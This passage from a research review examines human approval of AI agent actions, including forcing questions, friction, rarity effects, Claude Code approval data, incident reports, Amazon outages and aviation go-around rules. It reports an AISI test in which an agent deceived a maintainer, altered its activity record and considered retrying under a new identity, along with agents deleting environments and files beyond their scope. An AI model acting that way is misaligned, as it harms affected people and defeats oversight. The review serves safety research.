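None of the forcing methods differed reliably from the control group in how often people accepted a bad plan. The paper concludes that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance most effectively, but its advantage was significant when compared with the other question, not with the control group. People found doing both exercises more helpful, but it didn't measurably improve their results, so approvers' opinions would be a poor basis for choosing a checklist.

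The reported effect size is fairly large. It implies that people given the assumptions question accepted bad plans roughly 15 to 19 percentage points less often than people given the what-if question, if the average rate was between 20% and 80%. However, the test treated 285 judgements as independent although each person made three of them, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

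An appendix to the paper reports a second analysis, adjusted for individual differences, with the opposite result. Adjusted accuracy is lowest with the assumptions question (33%), followed by both exercises (42%), no questions (52%) and the what-if question (58%). The researchers may have accidentally counted errors as correct answers in this analysis, which would explain why the order of the four groups is exactly reversed from the main results, as is the comparison between faulty and correct plans. If so, the assumptions question cut the error rate from 52% to 33%. But the appendix also gives two very different p-values for this comparison, 0.002 and 0.33. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the assumptions question is better than no question.

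Interviews with 12 other people show how the question about assumptions can help. One participant skimmed the AI's text and did not know where to start checking. When asked the question, this person returned to the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source material. For a plan to delete a stray file named "~", the same question could lead an approver to ask whether the shell will read the tilde as a file name or as the home directory.

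The list of assumptions is a weak point, though. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the options for the experiment, and the researchers fixed the materials in advance. An agent that misunderstands its own command may leave the relevant assumption off the list. A checklist written independently of the agent could include an item for the full path of anything the plan will delete.

### When forced reasoning does not help

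Cognitive forcing has failed more clearly in other settings. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a study of psychiatrists' attitudes to decision support, described it as promising but untested in psychiatric care. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) then published an experiment in *Scientific Reports* that tested three forcing methods. The 373 participants received recommendations from a biased AI and judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. According to the summary by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) in *AI Watchdog*, none of the methods reduced the influence of the AI's bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

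Need for cognition is a personality trait, the tendency to take on demanding thinking voluntarily. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier research showing that people high in this trait benefit more from cognitive forcing. A compulsory rule may therefore help least the people who are least likely to check without one. The psychiatric task also differs from most approvals because a biased recommendation can agree with the reviewer's own prejudice, and more thought may then produce more reasons to accept it. An approver has no similar prejudice in favour of an action such as deleting a home directory, but may well want to believe that the agent is nearly finished.

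Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran a test in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation in conversation with an AI. At set points, the AI tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand, before they made a decision. For some participants, a separate monitor displayed a warning when it detected manipulation. Others saw the warning and had to write a reply to it before continuing.

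The control group followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the group given the warning alone and 63.0% for the group given the warning and the required reply. Only the warning alone differed significantly from the control group. Adding the reply brought no detectable benefit, but with 30 people per group and no significant difference between the two warning groups, the results don't establish that it did harm. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand, with or without an exercise, also did not significantly reduce compliance.

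The warning resembles a note that an automated reviewer might add to a permission prompt, so the result is relevant to approval steps that combine software with a person. But the participants would never stay in the hotels they chose, and the researchers counted unanswered decisions as resistance. Most participants (80%) never flagged a manipulative message, and the warning did not work by making people better at flagging them. An organisation that asked approvers to report suspicious requests could therefore miss a change in what those approvers allow.

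Adding friction to security warnings has had more encouraging results. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Komanduri and colleagues, 2013), cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, tested designs that temporarily blocked a risky action and drew the user's attention to the warning. These designs made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. Responding to a security warning is more like approving an agent's command than meal planning or psychiatry is, because the user also decides whether to let software do something.

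Together, these experiments support using steps that lead the person to the relevant fact rather than steps that ask for general reflection. For example, an approver who must type the name of the folder that a command will delete has to at least find that name, whereas they could write "I have considered the risks" without looking at the command. With repetition, typing the name could still become a habit, and *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people assign to language models, notes findings that forcing can worsen automation bias.

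### Friction on refusal

A delay or extra click can also make decisions worse if it is added to the wrong option. In *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025), a simulated clinician could accept an AI's assessment of depression and trauma with one click but had to confirm any decision to override it. Across 480,000 simulated cases, the confirmation step raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points.

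Cenacchi and colleagues present this as an improvement in reliability, but higher acceptance is an improvement only if the AI was right in the additional cases. The simulation is a useful warning about the design, but the size of the effect is not evidence of how clinicians respond to it. The program converted an override into an acceptance whenever its calculated probability fell below a chosen threshold, so adding friction had to increase acceptance.

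*Bias in the Loop* (2025) provides human evidence for the same danger. Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave AI suggestions to 2,784 people annotating data and required some of them to correct any error they flagged. This requirement reduced their engagement and made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Annotation is repetitive work with low stakes, but people who approve agent actions face a similar incentive, because rejecting an action creates work that approving it avoids.

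A simple calculation shows why the position of the effort matters. Suppose an approver loses *L* by allowing a dangerous action and *D* by refusing a safe one. Approving takes effort worth *a*, refusing takes effort worth *b*, and the approver thinks the action is dangerous with probability *q*. On average, approving costs *qL* + *a* and refusing costs (1 − *q*)*D* + *b*. Refusing is therefore the cheaper choice when

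*q* > (*D* + *b* − *a*) / (*L* + *D*).

If *L* is $100, *D* is $5 and neither answer takes effort, the approver should refuse when the chance of danger is above 4.8%. Adding $2 worth of effort to refusal raises this threshold to 6.7%, so more dangerous actions get through. Adding it to approval instead lowers the threshold to 2.9%. Adding the same effort to both answers takes more time without changing the threshold.

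Permission prompts often make refusing take more effort than approving. In Claude Code, approving takes one keystroke, but a user who refuses has to write a comment to keep the agent working. A safer design would let the user refuse immediately and apply any wait or question only to approval. The same wait or question would have to apply to "don't ask again" and "switch to auto mode", because otherwise an impatient user could avoid it by granting a much wider permission.

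In the calculation, even well-placed friction makes the approver more willing to refuse but no better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, so they refuse more of both. To improve the approver's judgement, the extra step has to give them more information, such as the full path or the list of affected files.

### Time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of a time limit that forces people to hurry, the opposite of a minimum review time. In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI estimates. In each round, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

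AI help improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing incorrect advice. These changes were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, and the experts generally relied more on the AI.

Researchers can express this reliance as the weight of advice,

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

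For example, an expert might first estimate 40%, see an AI estimate of 70% and settle on 55%. The expert has moved 15 of the 30 points toward the AI's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. If 40% was correct, the advice has caused an error of 15 points. With a weight of 0.6, the error would be 18 points. Time pressure can thus make mistakes larger without making them more frequent.

Approving the deletion of a directory is a yes-or-no decision, so the severity result does not carry over directly. The heavier reliance might, because relying slightly more on the agent's account may change an approver's no into a yes. Earlier experiments had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one from 2008 in which people relied more on automation under time pressure, and another from 2022 in which they relied on it less. The difficulty of checking the automation's output may explain part of the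 difference.

More experienced pathologists, and those who were more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. These are associations, so training people to feel confident might not reduce their reliance. The unaided round always came first, so some of the improvement with AI could come from practice.

For approval steps, the study supports protecting the time margin, but not any particular minimum. Removing a deadline that makes people hurry gives time to those who need it, but forcing people to wait after they have decided may only delay them.

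In *More Harm Than Good?* (2016), Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues found that people disregard security messages much less often when the messages appear at a quieter moment than when they interrupt another task, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues report. This suggests holding non-urgent approval requests until the user finishes a sentence or switches windows. An agent can usually wait or work on something else, so the delay does little harm and puts no extra burden on the approver.

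### When dangerous requests are rare

Extra time may do little to help an approver who no longer expects to find anything. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested the effect of rarity by asking people to look for tools in images that resembled baggage X-rays. They varied only the share of images that contained a tool.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed |
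|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In the X-ray task, participants gave up searching sooner when there were few tools to find. This result fills a gap in the evidence on agent approvals, although searching a cluttered picture is different from understanding a command.

Rarity is unlikely to explain all of Anthropic's result, since its testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, nearly three times the miss rate in the 1% condition. Still, because of the rarity effect, high catch rates from experiments where half the requests are bad will probably not hold in ordinary use.

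Using seeded tests to keep approvers alert would also add to their workload. Suppose 1,000 requests include 10 dangerous ones, and approvers miss them at the same rates as people in the X-ray task. They would be expected to miss three. Adding 100 seeded requests would raise the dangerous share from 1% to 10% and reduce the expected number of real misses from 3 to 1.6. Approvers would therefore handle 10% more requests to prevent an average of 1.4 misses. This might be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for edits to a draft.

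Short periods of practice may be a less demanding alternative. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* that rarity mainly made people less willing to report a target, not less able to recognise one. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a brief retraining period with common targets and full feedback worked. People remained more willing to report targets after they became rare again and the feedback stopped.

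### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate friction, staff rotation and regular skill practice to keep people capable of overseeing agents. They treat attention and skill as things an organisation must maintain, which fits Bainbridge's observation that operators lose abilities they do not use. The experiments support the three measures to very different degrees.

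The evidence for friction varies with its design. A ten-second pause helped people who trusted the AI highly, and blocking a risky action led to better-informed security decisions. Requiring people to answer questions about plans did not reliably outperform asking none, and requiring a reply to a warning had no detectable benefit over the warning alone. An organisation that adopts friction would do best to use it on a few actions with large possible losses, apply it to approving but not to refusing, and make the approver find a specific fact. It should also measure needless refusals, since a delay that merely makes approval tiresome can increase them along with correct refusals.

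None of these experiments tested rotation. The best indirect evidence is the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% later. If rotation kept everyone at the early rate, it would prevent up to 12 misses per 100 dangerous commands, but 83 would still get through. This estimate is optimistic if part of the decline was a selection effect. A new approver would also need time to learn what the agent is doing, which reduces the time margin unless the organisation adds staff. Rotation therefore looks more useful for people who already catch most dangerous requests than for those who catch few.

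Skill practice has stronger support if it includes feedback. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed nearly twice the share of hidden defects after feedback, though practice alone may have helped. The retraining result from visual search suggests that practice should contain many dangerous examples, even if real work contains almost none. Approvers could spend ten minutes at the start of a shift judging 20 simulated requests copied from real ones, half of them altered to be dangerous, with an explanation after each answer. Nobody appears to have tested such a session with agent approvals. A fair trial would give another group the same 20 requests without feedback, then compare both groups' misses and false alarms on rare seeded requests over the following weeks.

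## Approval logs and incidents from agents in use

Logs from commercial products cover far more approval decisions than experiments do, and the people making them have their own files and deadlines. But nobody has sorted the logged requests into safe and dangerous ones, whereas researchers running an experiment know which requests are dangerous because they planted them. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which published most of them to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with an automated reviewer.

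### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. Refusals seem to have fallen from 7% to 3%, but neither article specifies which users or months its figure covers. If refusals did fall, users may have paid less attention, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands that deserved a refusal.

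Anthropic suggests that an approval rate as high as 97% means many users click through prompts reflexively, but the rate alone is weak evidence of this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) describes an automated reviewer that decides whether actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may go beyond the sandbox. It approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. Habituation cannot explain that figure because the reviewer is software, although the two products send different actions for review.

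The better evidence for reflexive clicking comes from comparing two kinds of approval in Claude Code. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual commands. These are presumably much the same people, so their low refusal rate for commands doesn't come from an unwillingness to say no to the agent.

One possible reason is that a developer may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day but only a few plans, which leaves more attention for each plan. Plans may also be easier to judge. Someone who asked for a tidier project can object to a plan that includes deleting the test data, but may not understand the equivalent shell command. If either explanation is right, replacing many small prompts with a few informative ones should help approvers catch more unwanted actions.

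But users may simply disagree with plans more often, however carefully they read. A plan contains many choices, and objecting to any one of them is enough to reject it. Suppose a user objects to any single step 3% of the time, the same as the refusal rate for prompts, and the objections are independent. The chance of an objection somewhere in a 16-step plan is then

1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 39%.

The whole contrast could therefore arise even if users scrutinize every step equally. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't built anything yet, and users may be objecting to a choice of software library rather than to a danger. To find out which explanation is right, a developer could show the same commands to some users one at a time and to others as a single plan, then count how many planted dangerous commands each group refused.

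### How users remove the prompts

The 97% figure leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

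Many of the allow rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A user with a Python rule would get no prompt if the agent deleted the home directory with a Python script, unless another safeguard detected it. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with allow rules. Nearly half of all users have given the agent almost unlimited permission if the percentages cover everyone, and about a quarter have if they cover only users with rules.

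Users also turn off more approval prompts as they gain experience. In Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. Anthropic described this as a steady accumulation of trust. But it added, in a passage reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that the product asks for approval by default, so part of the rise may reflect users adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had.

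The heaviest users are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who find the agent unreliable probably stop using it long before that. The rise from 20% to 40% therefore reflects both changes in individual behaviour and less trusting users leaving.

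As users gain experience, the rate at which they interrupt the agent also rises, from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research. Some people apparently stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. Interrupting an agent can save time when it is rewriting the wrong part of a program, but may come too late to prevent a deletion. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study that draws on 14 expert interviews, found that operators review outputs less critically as agents prove useful, and lose track of what the agents have done.

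Some users keep manual approval for particular kinds of work. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies that use Claude Code's automated reviewer. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, goes back to checking each tool call by hand when a session involves production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same before the agent sends out code reviews on his behalf. Engineers there also block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, in their settings. These personal decision thresholds leave the approver with few requests, each of which matters. However, Anthropic chose the interviewees as satisfied customers, so the interviews don't show how common the practice is or whether it catches more errors.

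### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred under manual approval and under its automated reviewer. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and included only users who had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

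In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer, the agent took an action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the overall risk depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. The following example shows how the order could reverse. All of its numbers are invented except the two percentages.

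| | Manual approval | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unintended harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

The automated reviewer would do worse overall if its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often. This is possible because, according to Vorwerck, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, and a longer session gives the safety systems more to flag. A longer session also gives the agent more chances to do harm, which would make the lower percentage more impressive. The true difference could be larger or smaller than the reported one, and determining which would require the number of sessions and actions in each mode.

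The users also chose their own mode, so differences in harm between modes may reflect differences in the work. If many people behave like the engineer at Gusto, manual sessions include more work on live systems, where a mistake is more likely to reach severity 7. Harm in a manual session does not prove that a person approved the harmful action, because an allow rule may have let it through without a prompt.

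Anthropic does not say which model did the grading or how well its grades agreed with those of human experts. If the grader resembled the automated reviewer, it might overlook the same harmful actions, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The article also gives no sample sizes. A gap of 3.9 percentage points could easily be due to chance with 100 flagged sessions in each group, but that would be unlikely with 500.

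The result is consistent with that of Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, which had different weaknesses. Together they make it plausible that the automated reviewer is at least as safe as approval prompts are when used the way most people use them. They don't show that it is safer than a careful approver. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

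### Public reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues started from damage rather than approval prompts. They collected 290 reports about 13 agent products, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from issues posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect yet. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

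A report could have several causes. The model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and the user's review to 105. Within those 105, Zhong and colleagues used two labels:

- In 80 reports, the user had let the agent's actions run without asking.
- In 31 reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action.

Since these add up to 111, six reports apparently had both problems.

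In the 80 auto-approved cases, nobody was looking at a prompt when the agent acted, so a checklist or minimum review time for the prompt would have made no difference. In the other group, the user may have read the prompt as carefully as possible. One example in the paper is a Codex prompt for a simple text replacement, which the agent had written as a dense chain of shell commands with an error check, an edit and a search. The user can either trust the commands or spend several minutes decoding them.

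The classification has no label for someone who received a clear prompt and approved a dangerous action anyway, so the study cannot show how common that is. Even with such a label, public reports would probably understate the problem, because people who complain about an agent are more likely to describe what it did than to admit they didn't read the prompt.

The reports also don't show how risky it is to switch prompts off. The 80 auto-approved reports make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. These similar shares don't show that bypassing adds no risk, because the reports cover other products and an earlier period, some describe flaws that had not hurt anyone, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions each mode had.

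The incidents are more useful for showing what happens after a bad action. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and attacks caused losses that users could not fully recover, and 31% were easy to reverse, for example with version control, so relying on review after execution would be a poor choice for many of these actions. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its delete protection to let it remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection was a technical barrier, but the user could turn it off for one task and forget to turn it back on.

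Of the users in the reports whose awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately. The share is almost certainly lower for agent use in general, because people who never notice a harm, such as a missing file, don't report it. The 8% who stayed unaware are in the data only because security researchers described their cases, which typically involved stolen passwords or keys.

### The AWS outage

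In December 2025 a system used by AWS customers was down for 13 hours. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon disputes the explanation and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions). The Decoder reports that the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon also says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption.

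Both sides can be partly right. An overly broad role is dangerous whoever holds it, but more so when the holder is an agent that may pick a drastic solution few engineers would consider. Zhong and colleagues found 50 reports in which a model understood the task but went beyond its scope.

A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push changes. In this case, however, it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

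It is unclear from the public accounts whether anyone saw a prompt for the deletion. An engineer may have approved it or turned the prompts off, or the extra access may have let the agent bypass the two-person rule. Better prompts might have helped only in the first case. A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the deletion in all three.

Amazon says it added numerous safeguards afterwards, and the one it names is mandatory peer review for production access. This is probably a better use of a person's attention than reviewing every command, because access requests are rarer and each review covers everything the agent could do with that access. It still depends on the reviewer noticing when a role grants too much access.

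Not every later account of the outage mentions the disagreement over its cause. Bollinger and colleagues describe it as an agent autonomously choosing to rebuild a production environment during a routine bug fix, and their summary omits Amazon's explanation. Anyone who counts such incidents to compare approval rules would first have to determine what caused them.

### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

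In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours after a faulty software deployment. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the site's infrastructure, then told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need approval from more senior engineers for any AI-assisted changes, according to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. An internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was deleted before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times.

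Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It also says that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

In this version of events, an approval step that covers only an agent's actions would not have applied, because the agent gave advice and a person acted on it. Accepting the advice looks like an error of commission. A rule requiring sign-off on the resulting change could have brought in a second person, but that person would have needed to know that the wiki was out of date to catch the mistake.

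The reported rule would also be hard to apply. Somebody has to decide whether a change counts as AI-assisted, and an engineer who only asked a chatbot for advice might not declare it. If most engineers use AI for most of their work, the rule covers nearly every change. If a senior engineer signs for eight colleagues who each make five changes a day, and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the reviews would take ten hours a day. The senior engineer would have to skim them or the colleagues would have to wait.

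Business Insider then reported a broader measure, based on internal documents. According to NDTV, Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, under which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. This is consistent with Amazon's denial if the reset applied to all changes, not only those made with AI. The extra review also depends on the importance of the system, which is easier to establish than whether someone used AI.

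Amazon does not appear to have published any results from the reset. The company has said it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it has not released data that would allow independent analysis, as Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes. In October 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline for software engineers that emphasises outcomes over the tools they use. A permanent sign-off rule that applied only to AI-assisted work would fit poorly with that guideline.

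### The maintainer who refused

In the clearest recent case of a person stopping a harmful agent, the person had never agreed to supervise one. The case arose while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

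In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

Unlike a developer answering permission prompts, the maintainer had not set the agent's task and gained nothing from its completion, the separation of roles that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. They were also reviewing a proposed change to their own project, where close reading is a normal part of the job and doing nothing is safe because a change stays out until someone accepts it. A coding agent's user delays the work by not answering, because the agent can't continue until they do.

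These differences may explain the refusal, but one success is weak evidence of how reliable such reviewers are. Under the formula Srivastava uses for seeded tests, a single catch shows only that the miss rate is below 95%, at 95% confidence. The agent persisted when someone publicly challenged its proposal. It altered the record of its earlier activity to look harmless and considered trying again under a new identity, so one correct refusal might not have ended the attempt.

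AISI says that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It does not treat the case as proof that human review is enough. Its security team noticed the activity through general network monitoring on 28 July 2026, three days after the unauthorised behaviour began. AISI has since started adding finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block actions during a test. It is also changing its tests so that containment does not depend on an agent choosing to stay within bounds.

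### Good refusals and untried rules

AISI could tell that the maintainer was right to refuse because it had the agent's full record and investigated the run. Ordinary approval logs contain only the user's decision, so if dangerous requests are rare, a 97% approval rate could mean that users catch all of them or none.

Anthropic's set of 52 real agent actions comes closer to a count of good refusals. In each case, an agent went beyond what an employee wanted, and either the employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Anthropic says the set is small because an agent must first attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone must then capture and label it. Anthropic used the set to test its automated reviewer and does not say how many of the 52 were refusals, so the set does not show how often people catch such actions.

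A developer could estimate how often human reviewers miss dangerous requests by having experts label random samples of refused and approved requests. Most of the work would be labeling the approved ones. If 1 approved request in 1,000 was dangerous, the experts would have to read 10,000 to find about ten misses. They would also need to see what the agent had done before each request.

Even a correctly labelled refusal doesn't show how much harm it prevented. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete them from a shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. If the user had refused, the branches would have survived, and nobody would have learned whether colleagues had backups.

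Comparing incidents before and after a new rule can mislead because organisations tend to introduce rules after an unusually bad period, as Amazon reportedly did after several outages in one week. The following months would probably be better even without the new rule. Models, staff and workloads also change over the same months.

Randomly assigning the rule to some teams or sessions would deal with both problems, but the trial would have to be large because serious incidents are rare. Suppose they occur in 1 of every 1,000 sessions and a new rule halves that rate. A trial would need about 47,000 sessions with the rule and 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The developer of a popular agent could collect that many sessions quickly, but a company with 50 programmers who each run five sessions a day would need about 376 working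 days.

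## Decision gates and time margins in aviation, nuclear power and trading

Airlines, nuclear plants and banks have long used rules like those now proposed for agents. Airlines set conditions under which a crew must abandon a landing, nuclear designers compare the time operators have to act with the time they need, and banks make traders confirm unusual orders. Some of these organisations also record what people do when a rule applies, but the makers of coding agents have barely begun to do this.

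### The stabilised-approach gate

An approach is stable when the aircraft is on the correct path to the runway, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its landing gear and flaps set. Airlines fix a height, called a gate, by which the approach must be stable. If it isn't, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. This rule spares pilots from having to decide whether to continue an unstable approach in the last minute or so of a flight.

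Crews rarely obey the rule to go around when an approach is unstable. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, write that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95% to 97% of those to a landing. A couple of airlines said privately that their compliance was close to 100%, so low compliance is not inevitable.

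Claude Code users approve 93% or 97% of permission prompts, according to two figures from Anthropic. These rates are similarly high, but they cover all requests, most of which are presumably safe. The pilots' figure is more informative because it covers only cases in which the rule required them to stop.

Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, so breaking the rule is not necessarily a dangerous mistake. *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, reports that an unstable approach contributed to 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. Blajev and Curtis cite a 16-year study in which a go-around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, where an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway. That share is higher partly because about half of landing excursions followed a stable approach that went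 wrong only during the landing, so a crew can pass the gate and still need to go around later.

### How airlines measure compliance

Airlines can check compliance because the aircraft records its speed, height and descent rate, but they still have to decide what counts as unstable. Data4Safety's *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), from a programme that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency coordinates, uses 12 criteria. An approach counts as unstable if it meets three of them above 500 feet or one below 500 feet. The programme's experts tested the method on about 1.4 million flights.

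This is looser than the rule pilots are supposed to follow. Most airlines require a go-around when an approach breaches a single criterion, but many of their monitoring programmes report only approaches with more than one breach. The thresholds differ too. The Flight Safety Foundation limits the descent rate to 1,000 feet per minute, while Data4Safety's first trigger is 1,200 feet per minute for five seconds. Its experts found that a trigger of about 1,000 feet per minute for three seconds produced too many false positives.

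A crew can therefore break the rule without appearing in the airline's statistics. Blajev and Curtis ask why crews should worry about minor breaches if their managers do not want to hear about them. A company that required approval for every file deletion but reviewed only the large ones would raise the same question about small deletions.

Managers also knew little about how often crews complied. Of the 128 who took part in a survey, only 34 estimated the industry's compliance rate, and their average guess was 20%, when the actual rate was about 3%. The 54 who estimated their own company's rate gave an average of 34%. Most of the managers who opened the survey didn't finish it, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

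### Why pilots continue

Blajev and Curtis also report a survey of 2,340 pilots, each of whom described one unstable approach or go-around. If a pilot had recently experienced both, the researchers randomly chose which one to ask about. This makes the two groups of pilots comparable, but not their flights.

| Answers from pilots who had experienced both | Recalled a go-around | Recalled landing from an unstable approach |
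|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (scale of 1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| We should not have made the decision we did (1 to 6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |
| Company policy on go-arounds is one I agree with (1 to 6) | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| My company reprimands pilots for unstable landings | 50% | 45% |
| Wind shear was present | 20% | 13% |
| Visual reference was insufficient | 19% | 10% |

Most pilots who continued thought at the time that they could manage the approach, and many later regretted continuing. Fatigue and company pressure differed little between these pilots and those who went around. But across the whole survey, 56% of pilots who went around recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed.

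Some of the difference in perceived risk probably reflected a real difference in risk, since wind shear and poor visibility were more common on the flights that ended in a go-around. Memory may have increased the difference, because a safe landing makes an approach look less risky afterwards.

Blajev and Curtis conclude that pilots who continue find the criteria unrealistic. The table supports this only weakly, because both groups agreed with their company's policy to about the same extent. A separate exercise on hypothetical landings supports it better. Pilots thought they should be on the correct path by roughly 800 feet but could correct their speed and descent rate until about 500 feet. Under a rule requiring full stability at 1,000 feet, they will therefore often have to abandon a landing that they expect to correct.

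This resembles the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley blame on false alarms, but the rule applied to only about one approach in 27, so the pilots were not clicking through hundreds of prompts. They could usually ignore the rule without harm.

### Moving the gate

The Foundation's response was to propose a less demanding rule. It offered the new gates for trial before any formal change to its guidelines.

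| Height above ground | Earlier guidance | 2017 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Go around if unstable in cloud or poor visibility | Have flaps and landing gear set, or continue only if the crew can be stable by 500 feet |
| 500 feet | Go around if unstable in clear weather | Be fully stable, or continue only if the crew can achieve this by 300 feet |
| 300 feet | A limit only for approaches that circle the airport | Go around if unstable |

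Going around also carries risks, which is one reason to avoid unnecessary go-arounds. Crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit, in about one in ten go-arounds.

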